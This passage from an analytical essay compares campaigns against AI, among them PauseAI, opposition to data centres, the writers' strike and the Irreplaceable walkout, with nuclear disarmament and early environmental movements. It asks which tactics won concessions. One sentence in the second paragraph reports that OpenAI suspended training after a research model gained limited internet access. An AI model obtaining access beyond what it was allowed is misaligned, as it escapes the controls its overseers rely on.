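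The group also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. The debate took place in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs can press ministers but cannot change the law. In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference in the European Parliament, where one MEP told the organisers that she agreed with them but needed more public support before she could act. Her response supports the organisers' view that politicians need pressure as well as arguments, but also shows how little pressure the organisers had created by then.

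OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. On 18 August, three weeks before Coxon resigned, it announced a two-week pause in some training, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026). On 20 September, days after the Downing Street protest, it went further and suspended both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes the second pause to a research model gaining limited access to the internet, and does not connect the decision to protests. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, after tightening its own controls.

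## Who has organised against AI over work, weapons, surveillance and data centres?

People who object to particular uses of AI have won more victories than those who fear that it will end humanity. Most of those who won had some leverage over the decision-makers, because they could stop work, for example, or vote out the council that had to approve a building. PauseAI's volunteers cannot stop work at Google DeepMind or vote out its leaders.

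### Military contracts

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would let the contract lapse the following year. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

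The employees had leverage because skilled AI engineers were scarce and could easily find work at a rival. Google could also afford to give up the contract, which brought in very little compared with its other business. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. It could do this without the employees' consent because they had won a company policy, not a contract or a law.

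Customers have also tried to influence military contracts. After OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in early 2026, campaigners urged people to quit ChatGPT. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, they estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations and cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. Psst.org did not verify either figure. The second looks doubtful because OpenAI was not publicly traded and 200,000 subscriptions at $20 a month bring in only about $48 million a year. The campaigners also say that Sam Altman told staff he had handled the deal badly.

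### Killer robots

Human Rights Watch and other nongovernmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. They want a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The campaigners cannot compel any army to give up these weapons, so they try to persuade enough governments to support a treaty that the rest become isolated. An earlier campaign used this approach to win the 1997 treaty banning landmines.

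Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014, but those meetings work by consensus, so any one country can block a treaty. The General Assembly does not require consensus, and in December 2024 it passed a non-binding resolution calling for further talks by 166 votes to three. The landmine campaigners avoided the consensus rule by negotiating outside the Geneva forum. The United States, Russia and China never joined their treaty, and their absence would matter even more for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because they are among the leading developers.

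### Facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union and local groups had campaigned for the ban. They had to persuade only a majority of the city's 11 supervisors, and eight voted in favour. The campaigners could also cite *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to 34.7% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

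Oakland, Boston and other cities followed, and in 2020 Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses in places open to the public. Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition software to American police that June, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd.

A city can ban its own police from using facial recognition, but it can't stop other police forces from using it. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking other forces to run searches for them. New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022, less than two years after passing it. San Francisco's ban is still in force and has lasted longer than Google's promise did.

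### The writers' strike

Hollywood's writers had a very direct form of leverage, because studios run out of things to film when nobody is writing. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, began its own strike in July. Pay was a large part of the dispute, but the writers also won rules on AI:

- Studios may not treat AI as a writer. They cannot, for example, generate a first draft with a chatbot and then pay a human the lower fee for a rewrite.
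- Studios may not require a writer to use AI, though a writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.
- Studios must tell a writer if any material they hand over came from AI.

The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on the writers' scripts, and the guild reserved the right to challenge it.

The actors' contract, agreed that November, requires studios to get consent and pay for digital replicas of performers. After a strike that lasted from July 2024 to June 2025, video game performers also won the right to suspend their consent to new uses of their replicas during a strike. Without that right, a company could keep producing dialogue in a striking actor's voice, and striking would give actors much less leverage.

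### The revolt against data centres

Opponents of data centres have delayed far more AI development than any of these campaigns has. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months.

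The second quarter was quieter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion, still more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch had started tracking in that period. The article also reports 843 groups, only ten more than in March, so their rapid growth had stopped, at least for the time being.

These totals combine projects that opponents blocked with projects that they only delayed, and count both at full value, however short the delay. Data Center Watch's first report, which covered 2023 to March 2025, counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed the other $93 billion.

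The count comes from 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company that sells the full reports. Its customers want warning of political risks to their projects, so it has some incentive to count generously, though it is not part of the campaign. Rogelberg notes that projects are also delayed because developers have trouble complying with regulations and getting power from an ageing grid.

### How a town stops a data centre

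A data centre needs land, water and a great deal of electricity, and its developer usually has to ask local or state officials for all three. Opponents can intervene at several stages:

1. Zoning. If the land is zoned for farming or housing, a council or county board has to approve a change after a public hearing. Residents need to win over only a handful of members, who live nearby and have to face the voters.
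2. Permits. Backup generators need permission to pollute the air, and cooling systems may need permission to draw water. Opponents can submit objections and appeal.
3. Utility hearings. State regulators decide whether to approve new power lines and who pays for them. A project becomes less attractive if the developer has to pay instead of other customers.
4. Ballots and courts. In many places residents can collect signatures to force a public vote, or sue if officials ignored the rules.

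In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments wanted to build six data centre buildings, each about 70 feet tall, on some 190 acres. Residents protested, signed petitions and spoke at public meetings about water, air quality and the cost of new infrastructure. Early in 2026 the company withdrew its applications for rezoning and for annexation by a town, blaming zoning changes that had delayed construction. The protests put pressure on the officials who control zoning, but this does not prove that they stopped the project.

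Delay can be expensive for a developer paying interest on its loans, but it can also send the project to another town. Neighbouring places have started to act before this happens. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, imposed a six-month moratorium although it had received no proposal. Independence County, Arkansas, halted data centres until the end of 2031 because its water supply is limited.

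Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces much of the movement against data centres to Memphis, Tennessee. Black-led groups there challenged the pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI and the lack of public oversight, but it opened anyway. Mahoney writes that developers are more likely to build in communities of colour, and that Black environmental activists have demanded a say over such projects for generations.

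The opposition to data centres now includes many conservatives. In South Carolina, Republicans have proposed limiting tax breaks for them. Democrats tend to cite environmental damage, while Republicans cite secrecy, property values and utility bills.

Some supporters of data centres say China is behind the movement. Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a $100 billion project in Utah, has claimed that Chinese entities fund the national groups. If so, this would be astroturfing, which means organising or funding a campaign so that it falsely appears spontaneous. Experts told Rogelberg that there was little evidence for the claim and that the opposition was organic. The movement does receive some openly declared outside money, including from the Climate Emergency Fund, but a donor in another state cannot easily get angry residents to fill a town hall in Wake County.

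### Statewide pauses and the November votes

Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums on data centres in early 2026. Maine came within one House vote of the first statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch. New York's legislature then passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul instead imposed her own one-year pause on large data centres (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*).

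Her executive order of 14 July pauses state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres, the very large facilities that run cloud services and AI, for up to a year. According to her press release, republished by WebWire as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers Launched by Governor*, the state will use the time to write rules that protect the environment and people who pay electricity bills. She also wants to repeal a sales tax exemption for massive data centres and help local areas get millions of dollars from new ones. The order therefore delays construction while the state settles the terms, without rejecting it. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, also ordered an audit and a pause in new connections to the electricity grid.

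On 3 November voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review certain developments more closely. The 40 results were:

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
| Banned some, such as large ones | 12 |
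| Imposed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Set zoning rules, required public votes or demanded financial guarantees | 5 |
| Rejected rezoning or other steps towards construction | 6 |
| Expressed opposition without binding anyone | 9 |

Mahoney reports that voters everywhere except Harwood banned data centres or halted all planned ones, but Bonatesta's breakdown shows that many of the measures did much less. Few causes still win 40 of 41 votes, though 21 of the 40 were in Ohio. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so the votes mostly took place where opponents were already organised.

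These victories have not yet made data centres a decisive issue in elections for office. Data Center Watch wrote in September that there was limited evidence the issue consistently determined who won. A voter can reject a local data centre and re-elect a senator who wants more of them on the same ballot.

### Trying to build one movement

In March 2026, organisations including SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, Christian groups, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration, reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, warns of AI replacing people in most jobs and repeats the Future of Life Institute's 2025 demand for a ban on developing superintelligence. The unions therefore endorsed a demand that had come from people worried about extinction. However, signing takes little effort and does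 not show that an organisation's members would strike or march over superintelligence.

Irreplaceable, an American nonprofit launched in August 2026, is trying to get such groups to act together. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions. It seeks "a say" in how AI is used, "a stake" in the economy and "a slowdown" to prevent AI that poses existential risks.

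Irreplaceable organised a national walkout for 20 October to demand that companies "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement (young climate activists) and Food & Water Watch. At least three other partners were mainly concerned with catastrophic risk: Trazzi's Stop the AI Race, Humans in Control, and Evitable, which David Krueger founded. The appeal quotes Hubinger and Coxon on extinction and includes a promise not to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. It also invokes the 1982 campaign for a nuclear freeze.

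According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), activists rallied in 50 cities and on college campuses, but only about two dozen gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. The activists wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set limits on AI. One sign read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and another read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

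Students were the main participants elsewhere. At SUNY Purchase, north of New York City, dozens walked out. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) quotes one who feared that AI would take the entry-level coding jobs graduates rely on, and another who said classmates could no longer write a basic essay. Students had made similar complaints in August, when more than 30 rallied at OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington. Common Dreams (2026) reported that police arrested several, and quoted a protester who worried about clean drinking water and finding a job after college.

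The British equivalent was the March Against the Machines on 5 December, which went from the BBC's headquarters in London to Downing Street. Mills names Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for civil disobedience, as organisers. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Socialist Worker, 2026) names only Pull the Plug. Both report hundreds of marchers. Marchers carried giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug invited climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, student and trade union groups to march in blocs.

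A coach brought 35 people from north Devon, where the energy company XLinks wants to build a huge data centre near Great Torrington. Cheryl, a farmer and local councillor, told Socialist Worker that she feared for the water supply after a severe drought. XLinks says its cooling system would recycle water and not drain local supplies.

British opponents of data centres have less power over them than many American ones, because ministers can take planning decisions away from councils. A campaigner against a data centre on Brick Lane, in east London, told the rally that the housing minister had pushed the plans through despite objections from residents and the council. British campaigners therefore have more reason than local opponents in America to take their protests to the national government.

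### What they share with those who fear extinction

Nearly all of these groups make some version of the argument from consent. Paul, from the Devon campaign, said that developers had "foisted" the project on residents without genuine consultation. Coxon thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build superintelligence. Both objected to companies imposing a risk, a dry reservoir in one case and human extinction in the other, on people who never agreed to it.

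They also share a target in the data centre, since training more capable models takes enormous amounts of computing power. Someone who fears extinction might therefore welcome a moratorium passed to protect an aquifer. But a local moratorium is a crude way to slow the most dangerous work. It can stop a data centre that would have handled video streaming or hospital records, while a company trains its next model in another state.

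The groups' aims differ so much that a remedy for one problem can leave the others unsolved. Suppose a company builds its next data centre in a remote desert, generates its own clean power, recycles its water and pays local people generously. That would remove most of the objections from Great Torrington, but the model trained there would be just as risky. If governments instead agreed to stop training more capable models, existing ones could still replace the graduates of SUNY Purchase, imitate actors and help police identify faces. A person who cares about only one of these problems has no reason to keep protesting once a government has solved it.

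The groups also differ over how much AI they want. Pull the Plug wants democratic oversight and regulation, which need not involve a halt. Irreplaceable says it wants AI that speeds up science and expands creativity. Humans in Control also wants AI that helps people. But its ultimate goal, which a Hollywood contract or a zoning rule does not advance, is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that nobody can control.

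Campaigners worried about extinction still have a practical reason to join these campaigns. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concrete, nearby harms get people to act and that extinction is the least effective opening message. The experiments on messages also support this view. Such alliances may or may not weaken the demand for safety, but they already have to reconcile very different timetables.

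Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* starts with recruiting people who are angry about data centres, electricity bills and layoffs. The group then wants to agree a shared agenda in 2027, make AI an election issue in 2028, push a new president and Congress to act in 2029, and have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. That pace is sensible for a new organisation that wants a federal law, but it would be too late for someone like Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer who fears extinction within two years.

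## What did the movements against nuclear weapons achieve?

The nuclear freeze campaign, which Irreplaceable invokes in its appeal, brought nearly a million people to a rally in New York on 12 June 1982. Five years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Whether the campaign helped cause the agreement depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

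According to the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, the historian Lawrence Wittner thinks public opinion, driven by the disarmament movement, was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons. Bone recounts in *Peace through Protest?* that Wittner had campaigned against the bomb himself and thought the effort ineffective until he read the government archives. Wittner identifies three waves of protest, which peaked in the late 1940s, around 1960 and in the early 1980s.

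### The scientists who built the bomb

The first campaigners were physicists and chemists who had worked on the weapon. In June 1945 a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the US Secretary of War. In the *Franck Report* (1945) the scientists called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They argued as follows:

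1. Foreign physicists already understood the basic science, so secrecy would protect America's lead for only a few years.
2. America could not corner the world's uranium, because a country as large as the Soviet Union would almost certainly have some.
3. A bigger arsenal would not make America safe, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first.
4. Only an international agreement with real inspections could prevent an arms race, and dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed.

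The Franck Report suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead. It also predicted that other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to the Nuclear Museum, neither President Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the report before the bombing of Hiroshima. A petition to Truman in July 1945 from the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues had no more effect.

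After the war the scientists took their case to Congress and the public. The political scientist David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that this is the usual pattern. He says experts on nuclear weapons mostly keep their disputes among themselves, and those who are losing turn to the public more out of desperation than out of faith in democracy.

They opposed the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have let military officers help run atomic research and threatened scientists with long prison terms for breaking secrecy. According to Garisto, the main Manhattan Project sites sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The League of Women Voters, a large labour federation and other civic groups backed them, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman had urged Congress to pass the bill but stopped supporting it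 before the end of November. In August 1946 he signed a different law that put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

Truman reversed himself within two months, while the scientists were lobbying hard, so they very probably caused the reversal. But they had unusual advantages, since they enjoyed enormous prestige and senators needed them to explain what an atom bomb was. They also won less than they wanted. The president could still order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces, and the commission went on to build thousands of them. The new law even stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

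The scientists failed to achieve their larger aim of international control. According to Wittner, public pressure led Truman to explore the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international atomic authority. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. As the Cold War intensified, Americans came to fear the Soviet Union more than the bomb, and the first wave of the movement collapsed.

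### Stopping the fallout

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on nearby islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Fallout contains strontium-90, which passes through milk into children's bones, so it gave people everywhere a personal reason to object to nuclear weapons.

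Scientists supplied much of the evidence against nuclear testing, and ordinary people spread it. Researchers in St Louis measured strontium-90 in baby teeth that local families sent them. The chemist Linus Pauling collected more than 11,000 scientists' signatures against testing. *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (Wittner, 2009) describes how new groups, including Women Strike for Peace and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), also campaigned to end the tests.

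According to Bone, President Eisenhower privately admitted in March 1958 that world opinion was more powerful than nuclear weapons "in obliging the United States to follow certain lines of policy". This is good evidence for Wittner's argument, since Eisenhower had no reason to flatter protesters in private. However, "world opinion" also included allied and neutral governments, which the Soviet Union was courting with offers to stop nuclear testing.

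The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all suspended tests in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and set off the largest nuclear explosion in history the following month. The Soviet authorities allowed only officially approved peace campaigns, so no Soviet equivalent of SANE could put political pressure on them over this. The United States then resumed testing too.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments into trying again to negotiate a test ban. Norman Cousins, a co-founder of SANE, carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. When they agreed a treaty in 1963, Cousins helped organise the public campaign that got it through the Senate. The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

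The crisis explains the treaty's timing better than protest does, since people had been marching for years. Public pressure may explain the terms, which ended the tests that frightened parents but let the weapons laboratories continue their work underground, as American military leaders had insisted. A simpler explanation is that governments could detect atmospheric tests from abroad, but the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to police a ban on underground ones.

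Families everywhere benefited from cleaner air, but the arms race continued. Meyer notes that the number of tests rose after 1963. Bone quotes Wittner's judgement that the movement became "a victim of its own success" because many people thought the problem was solved.

Wittner also credits protest with making nuclear weapons politically unusable. His best case is Vietnam, where the United States accepted defeat without using them against an enemy that had none. President Nixon complained that the "domestic and international uproar" would have damaged American foreign policy on all fronts. Fear of retaliation does not easily explain this restraint, though the Soviet Union and China did support North Vietnam. There were also military reasons for it, as a 1967 study for the Pentagon found that nuclear weapons would give American forces no decisive advantage. And the horror of Hiroshima might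 have created much of the public revulsion at nuclear weapons without any organised movement.

### Why so many people wanted a freeze

By the end of 1979, relations between the superpowers were deteriorating. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, NATO planned to put new missiles in Europe, and the US Senate had not ratified the latest arms treaty, SALT II. Several peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons on its own. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, thought this was the wrong demand. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that "the great majority of the American people" would agree to a halt if it applied to both sides.

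Randall Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" (1980) asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. Reductions would come later. People could understand this demand without knowing how many warheads fit on a missile, and Meyer observes that movements build around demands that fit on a placard. Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign Prevented an Apocalypse, So Can the Climate Movement* (2015) points out that making the freeze mutual reassured people who feared the Soviet Union as well as nuclear war.

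The freeze proposal also gave local volunteers something to do. In November 1980 activists in western Massachusetts put it on the ballot and won in 59 of 62 towns. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, adds that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day. Reagan then began a large military build-up, and some of his officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. This helped turn the local campaign into a national one. In autumn 1982 voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums. David Cortright, who led SANE at the time, writes for the Kroc Institute that more than 18 million people voted on it that year and 60% were in favour.

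Some experts opposed the campaign, but others supported it. Physicians for Social Responsibility taught people what one bomb would do to their own city. Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear weapons at the National Security Council under three presidents, organised a week of public events in 650 communities in April 1982.

### Why arms controllers criticised it

Reagan argued that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would make its lead permanent. Many supporters of arms control rejected that assessment but still disliked the freeze. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* sets out their main objection, that the proposal would take years to turn into a treaty and would distract from more practical proposals.

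For example, hydrogen bombs contain tritium, half of which decays about every 12 years. A complete ban on producing bomb materials would therefore gradually disable both arsenals, so a treaty would have to let reactors make a limited amount of tritium and let inspectors check that the limit was kept. Negotiators would also have to decide what to do about aircraft that can carry either ordinary or nuclear bombs.

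Stopping everything at once would not necessarily make war less likely either. Forsberg's freeze would have stopped America from building new bombers but let the Soviet Union improve its air defences. America's existing bombers would have become easier to shoot down, and its leaders might have felt less sure that they could retaliate after an attack.

Forsberg's supporters replied that ageing weapons would last for decades with spare parts, and that existing arms control only managed the arms race. Some arms controllers who doubted the freeze endorsed it anyway because it pressured Reagan to negotiate. The demand for a freeze was more useful as a way to express public alarm than as a draft treaty.

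### How politicians absorbed the Freeze

Reagan first attacked the nuclear freeze campaign, saying that "foreign agents" had helped start it, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets controlled it. His staff also considered subtler methods. Maar quotes a 1982 memo in which a White House aide argued that the administration had to adopt "freeze language" to win over any significant part of the movement.

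Members of Congress could vote for a nuclear freeze without voting to stop new weapons. In 1982 Reagan backed a rival resolution for a freeze that would begin only after the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their forces to equal levels. The freeze campaign's version lost in the House of Representatives that August by 204 votes to 202. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but with so many amendments that both supporters and opponents claimed victory. The resolution did not bind the president, and some members who voted for it also voted for the MX, a ten-warhead missile that a real freeze would have stopped. The campaign lost some of these supporters when it asked Congress to cut off money for such weapons. By then the Senate had already rejected a freeze.

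In March 1983 Reagan had also offered an alternative, the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". This plan to shoot down incoming missiles promised safety without an agreement with the Soviet Union. Maar thinks the Freeze lost momentum because of it. Meyer gives a more general explanation: people stop protesting once political institutions seem able to manage a problem, even if they have not solved it. Reagan had opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, and by 1984 he sounded much less warlike.

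The campaign made mistakes of its own. It moved its headquarters from St Louis to Washington and concentrated on Congress, and hundreds of thousands of local volunteers had no obvious next task. Five polls in 1983 found average support for a freeze of 72%, but in 1984 the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, endorsed a freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states. Many Americans evidently supported a freeze but did not base their vote for president on it.

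### Did the Freeze bring about the treaties?

The order of events helps to separate the possible causes:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers the "zero option": no new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrap their equivalents |
| March 1982 | Senators and representatives introduce the freeze resolution |
| April 1982 | Reagan says "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" |
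| June 1982 | New York rally |
| November 1983 | New American missiles arrive in Europe and the Soviets leave the talks on them |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| December 1987 | The INF Treaty bans both sides' ground-launched medium-range missiles |
| July 1991 | START I cuts long-range weapons |

Public pressure probably explains why Reagan softened his language on nuclear war in 1982. Gorbachev cannot explain it, because he came to power three years later. In a memo of 16 April, a White House aide proposed ways to weaken the Freeze campaign and advised against deriding its supporters. The next day Reagan said on the radio that nuclear war could not be won, and told those who protested against it, "I'm with you." Nobody has shown that the memo prompted the speech, but the speech fits what his staff were recommending.

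Protest also helped produce the zero option. The History News Network quotes Reagan's recollection that his secretary of state wanted early talks partly because of anti-nuclear feeling in Europe. Stan Riveles, a former American arms control negotiator, told the Wilson Center that the zero option was a ploy. The administration expected the Soviets to refuse, which would make the new missiles easier to sell to the public. But when Gorbachev accepted something very close to it, Reagan could hardly turn down his own proposal. Protest may therefore have contributed to the INF Treaty by pushing Reagan into an offer he did not expect to honour.

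Some historians give Reagan more credit and argue that he had always wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all such weapons. The remark supports both accounts. The idea was probably his own, since it horrified his advisers, but he linked it to political pressure.

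Another explanation is that the build-up bankrupted the Soviet Union. ZNetwork quotes George Bush saying that the Russians "couldn't keep up", and that the Cold War would have continued if America had listened to the "nuclear freezers". Economic trouble gave Gorbachev a reason to spend less on weapons, but it did not force him to disarm. A weak country can also rely more heavily on its nuclear weapons, as Russia did in 1993 when it dropped its promise never to use them first.

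Gorbachev's beliefs therefore mattered, and Western campaigners had some influence on them. He said his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, doctors and antiwar groups. He had reason to flatter the Western public, but Bone notes that Gorbachev's advisers included veterans of Pugwash, a series of meetings between scientists from East and West that began in 1957. The influence came mainly through experts who knew one another, and much less through mass protest.

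The INF Treaty also suited the American military, since the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States destroyed 846. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and kept the new American ones out of Europe. Reagan's supporters can reasonably say that he got a better result by deploying missiles that the Freeze movement opposed.

The movement did much to change Reagan's language and helped bring him to the negotiating table, but the treaties also depended on Gorbachev. David Patterson, a former editor of the State Department's published records, told the Wilson Center that the movement was one of several important influences on policy. This fits the evidence better than Wittner's view that it was a "critical factor". Wittner also claims that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s, which goes too far, since the US Navy began to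 deploy a new missile, Trident II, in 1990.

The written history is partisan. Peterson (2011) points out in *Peace through strength* that historians of Reagan tend to play down the Freeze, while memoirs by its former members dominate the writing about the movement. Cortright, for example, credits campaigners with helping to cut the MX from 200 planned missiles to 50 and to persuade Congress to stop funding nuclear tests in 1992. Both are concrete achievements, but ranchers and the Mormon Church had also fought the plan to base the MX in Utah and Nevada, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by 1992.

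### Sweden and Kazakhstan

Two countries gave up nuclear weapons, or the chance to build them, after strong opposition at home. Sweden began secret research on a bomb in 1945, and its supreme commander publicly called for one in 1954. Women in the governing Social Democratic party led the opposition, the party split, and the government kept postponing a decision while public support for a bomb fell. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Cost and strategy were also reasons not to build a bomb, because it would have taken money from the conventional forces and Swedish planners expected American help in a war. Opponents may have had the most effect by delaying the decision until the military case for a bomb had weakened.

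In Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had tested more than 400 bombs, radioactive gas escaped from an underground test in February 1989. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov went on television to call for a protest, and the movement that followed collected more than a million signatures. The last test there took place that October, and Kazakhstan's president closed the test site in 1991.

Independent Kazakhstan also inherited about 1,400 long-range warheads and sent the last of them to Russia in 1995. Protest explains the end of testing better than it explains the surrender of the warheads, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes and the United States offered money and security assurances in return for giving the warheads up.

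### What the movements did not achieve

No movement has abolished nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but nine countries now have them, more than during the Freeze. In 2017 campaigners won a United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two countries negotiated a new one. His administration wanted a deal that included China, but no negotiations had begun by December.

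On 19 November Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and promised to discuss nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting their arsenals. The statement did repeat Reagan's line from April 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, wants the three countries, along with Britain and France, to start by freezing the size of their nuclear forces.

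## What did environmental movements achieve?

About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970, and by the end of that year Congress had ordered carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by 90%. The nuclear freeze campaign, by contrast, got only a non-binding resolution. Environmental campaigns after 1970 did well against some dangers and badly against others, and at least one of their victories may have done harm.

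### Earth Day and the laws of the 1970s

Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, had the idea for Earth Day in August 1969, after an oil spill fouled beaches in Santa Barbara, California. He had read about teach-ins against the Vietnam War and wanted to hold similar events about pollution. According to *The Spirit of the First Earth Day* (Lewis, 1990), Nelson put a Republican congressman, Pete McCloskey, on the steering committee, and two big labour organisations gave money. The national office had a budget of about $190,000, and most of its staff were student volunteers. Local people organised most of the events, which took place on 2,000 college campuses and at 10,000 schools, according to the U.S. Senate's *Gaylord Nelson Promotes the First Earth Day*.

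Earth Day had no single demand like Randall Forsberg's freeze. Congress worked out what to do about pollution, and both parties voted for it:

| Law | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, 1970 | 375–1 | 73–0 |
| Clean Water Act, 1972 (overriding President Nixon's veto) | 247–23 | 52–12 |
| Endangered Species Act, 1973 | 355–4 | 92–0 |

The clean air figures come from Voteview's *91st Congress > House > Vote 268* and the Congressional Record. On clean water, the lawyer Daniel Estrin reports that 151 Democrats and 96 Republicans in the House voted to override a Republican president's veto, while 10 Democrats and 13 Republicans voted to sustain it.

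Public anger had so much effect in 1970 partly because Nixon expected to face Edmund Muskie, the Democratic senator who ran the pollution subcommittee, in the next presidential election. *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, by Daniels, Follett and Davis, describes how each man's proposals pushed the other to go further. When Muskie's bill was much tougher than the White House wanted, Nixon's environmental adviser wrote that "if we publicly oppose the bill, we will be hurt politically". Officials lobbied quietly to weaken it and failed. Like Eisenhower's private remark about world opinion, this memo is good evidence of public pressure. Reagan, by contrast, opposed a nuclear freeze and still won re-election easily.

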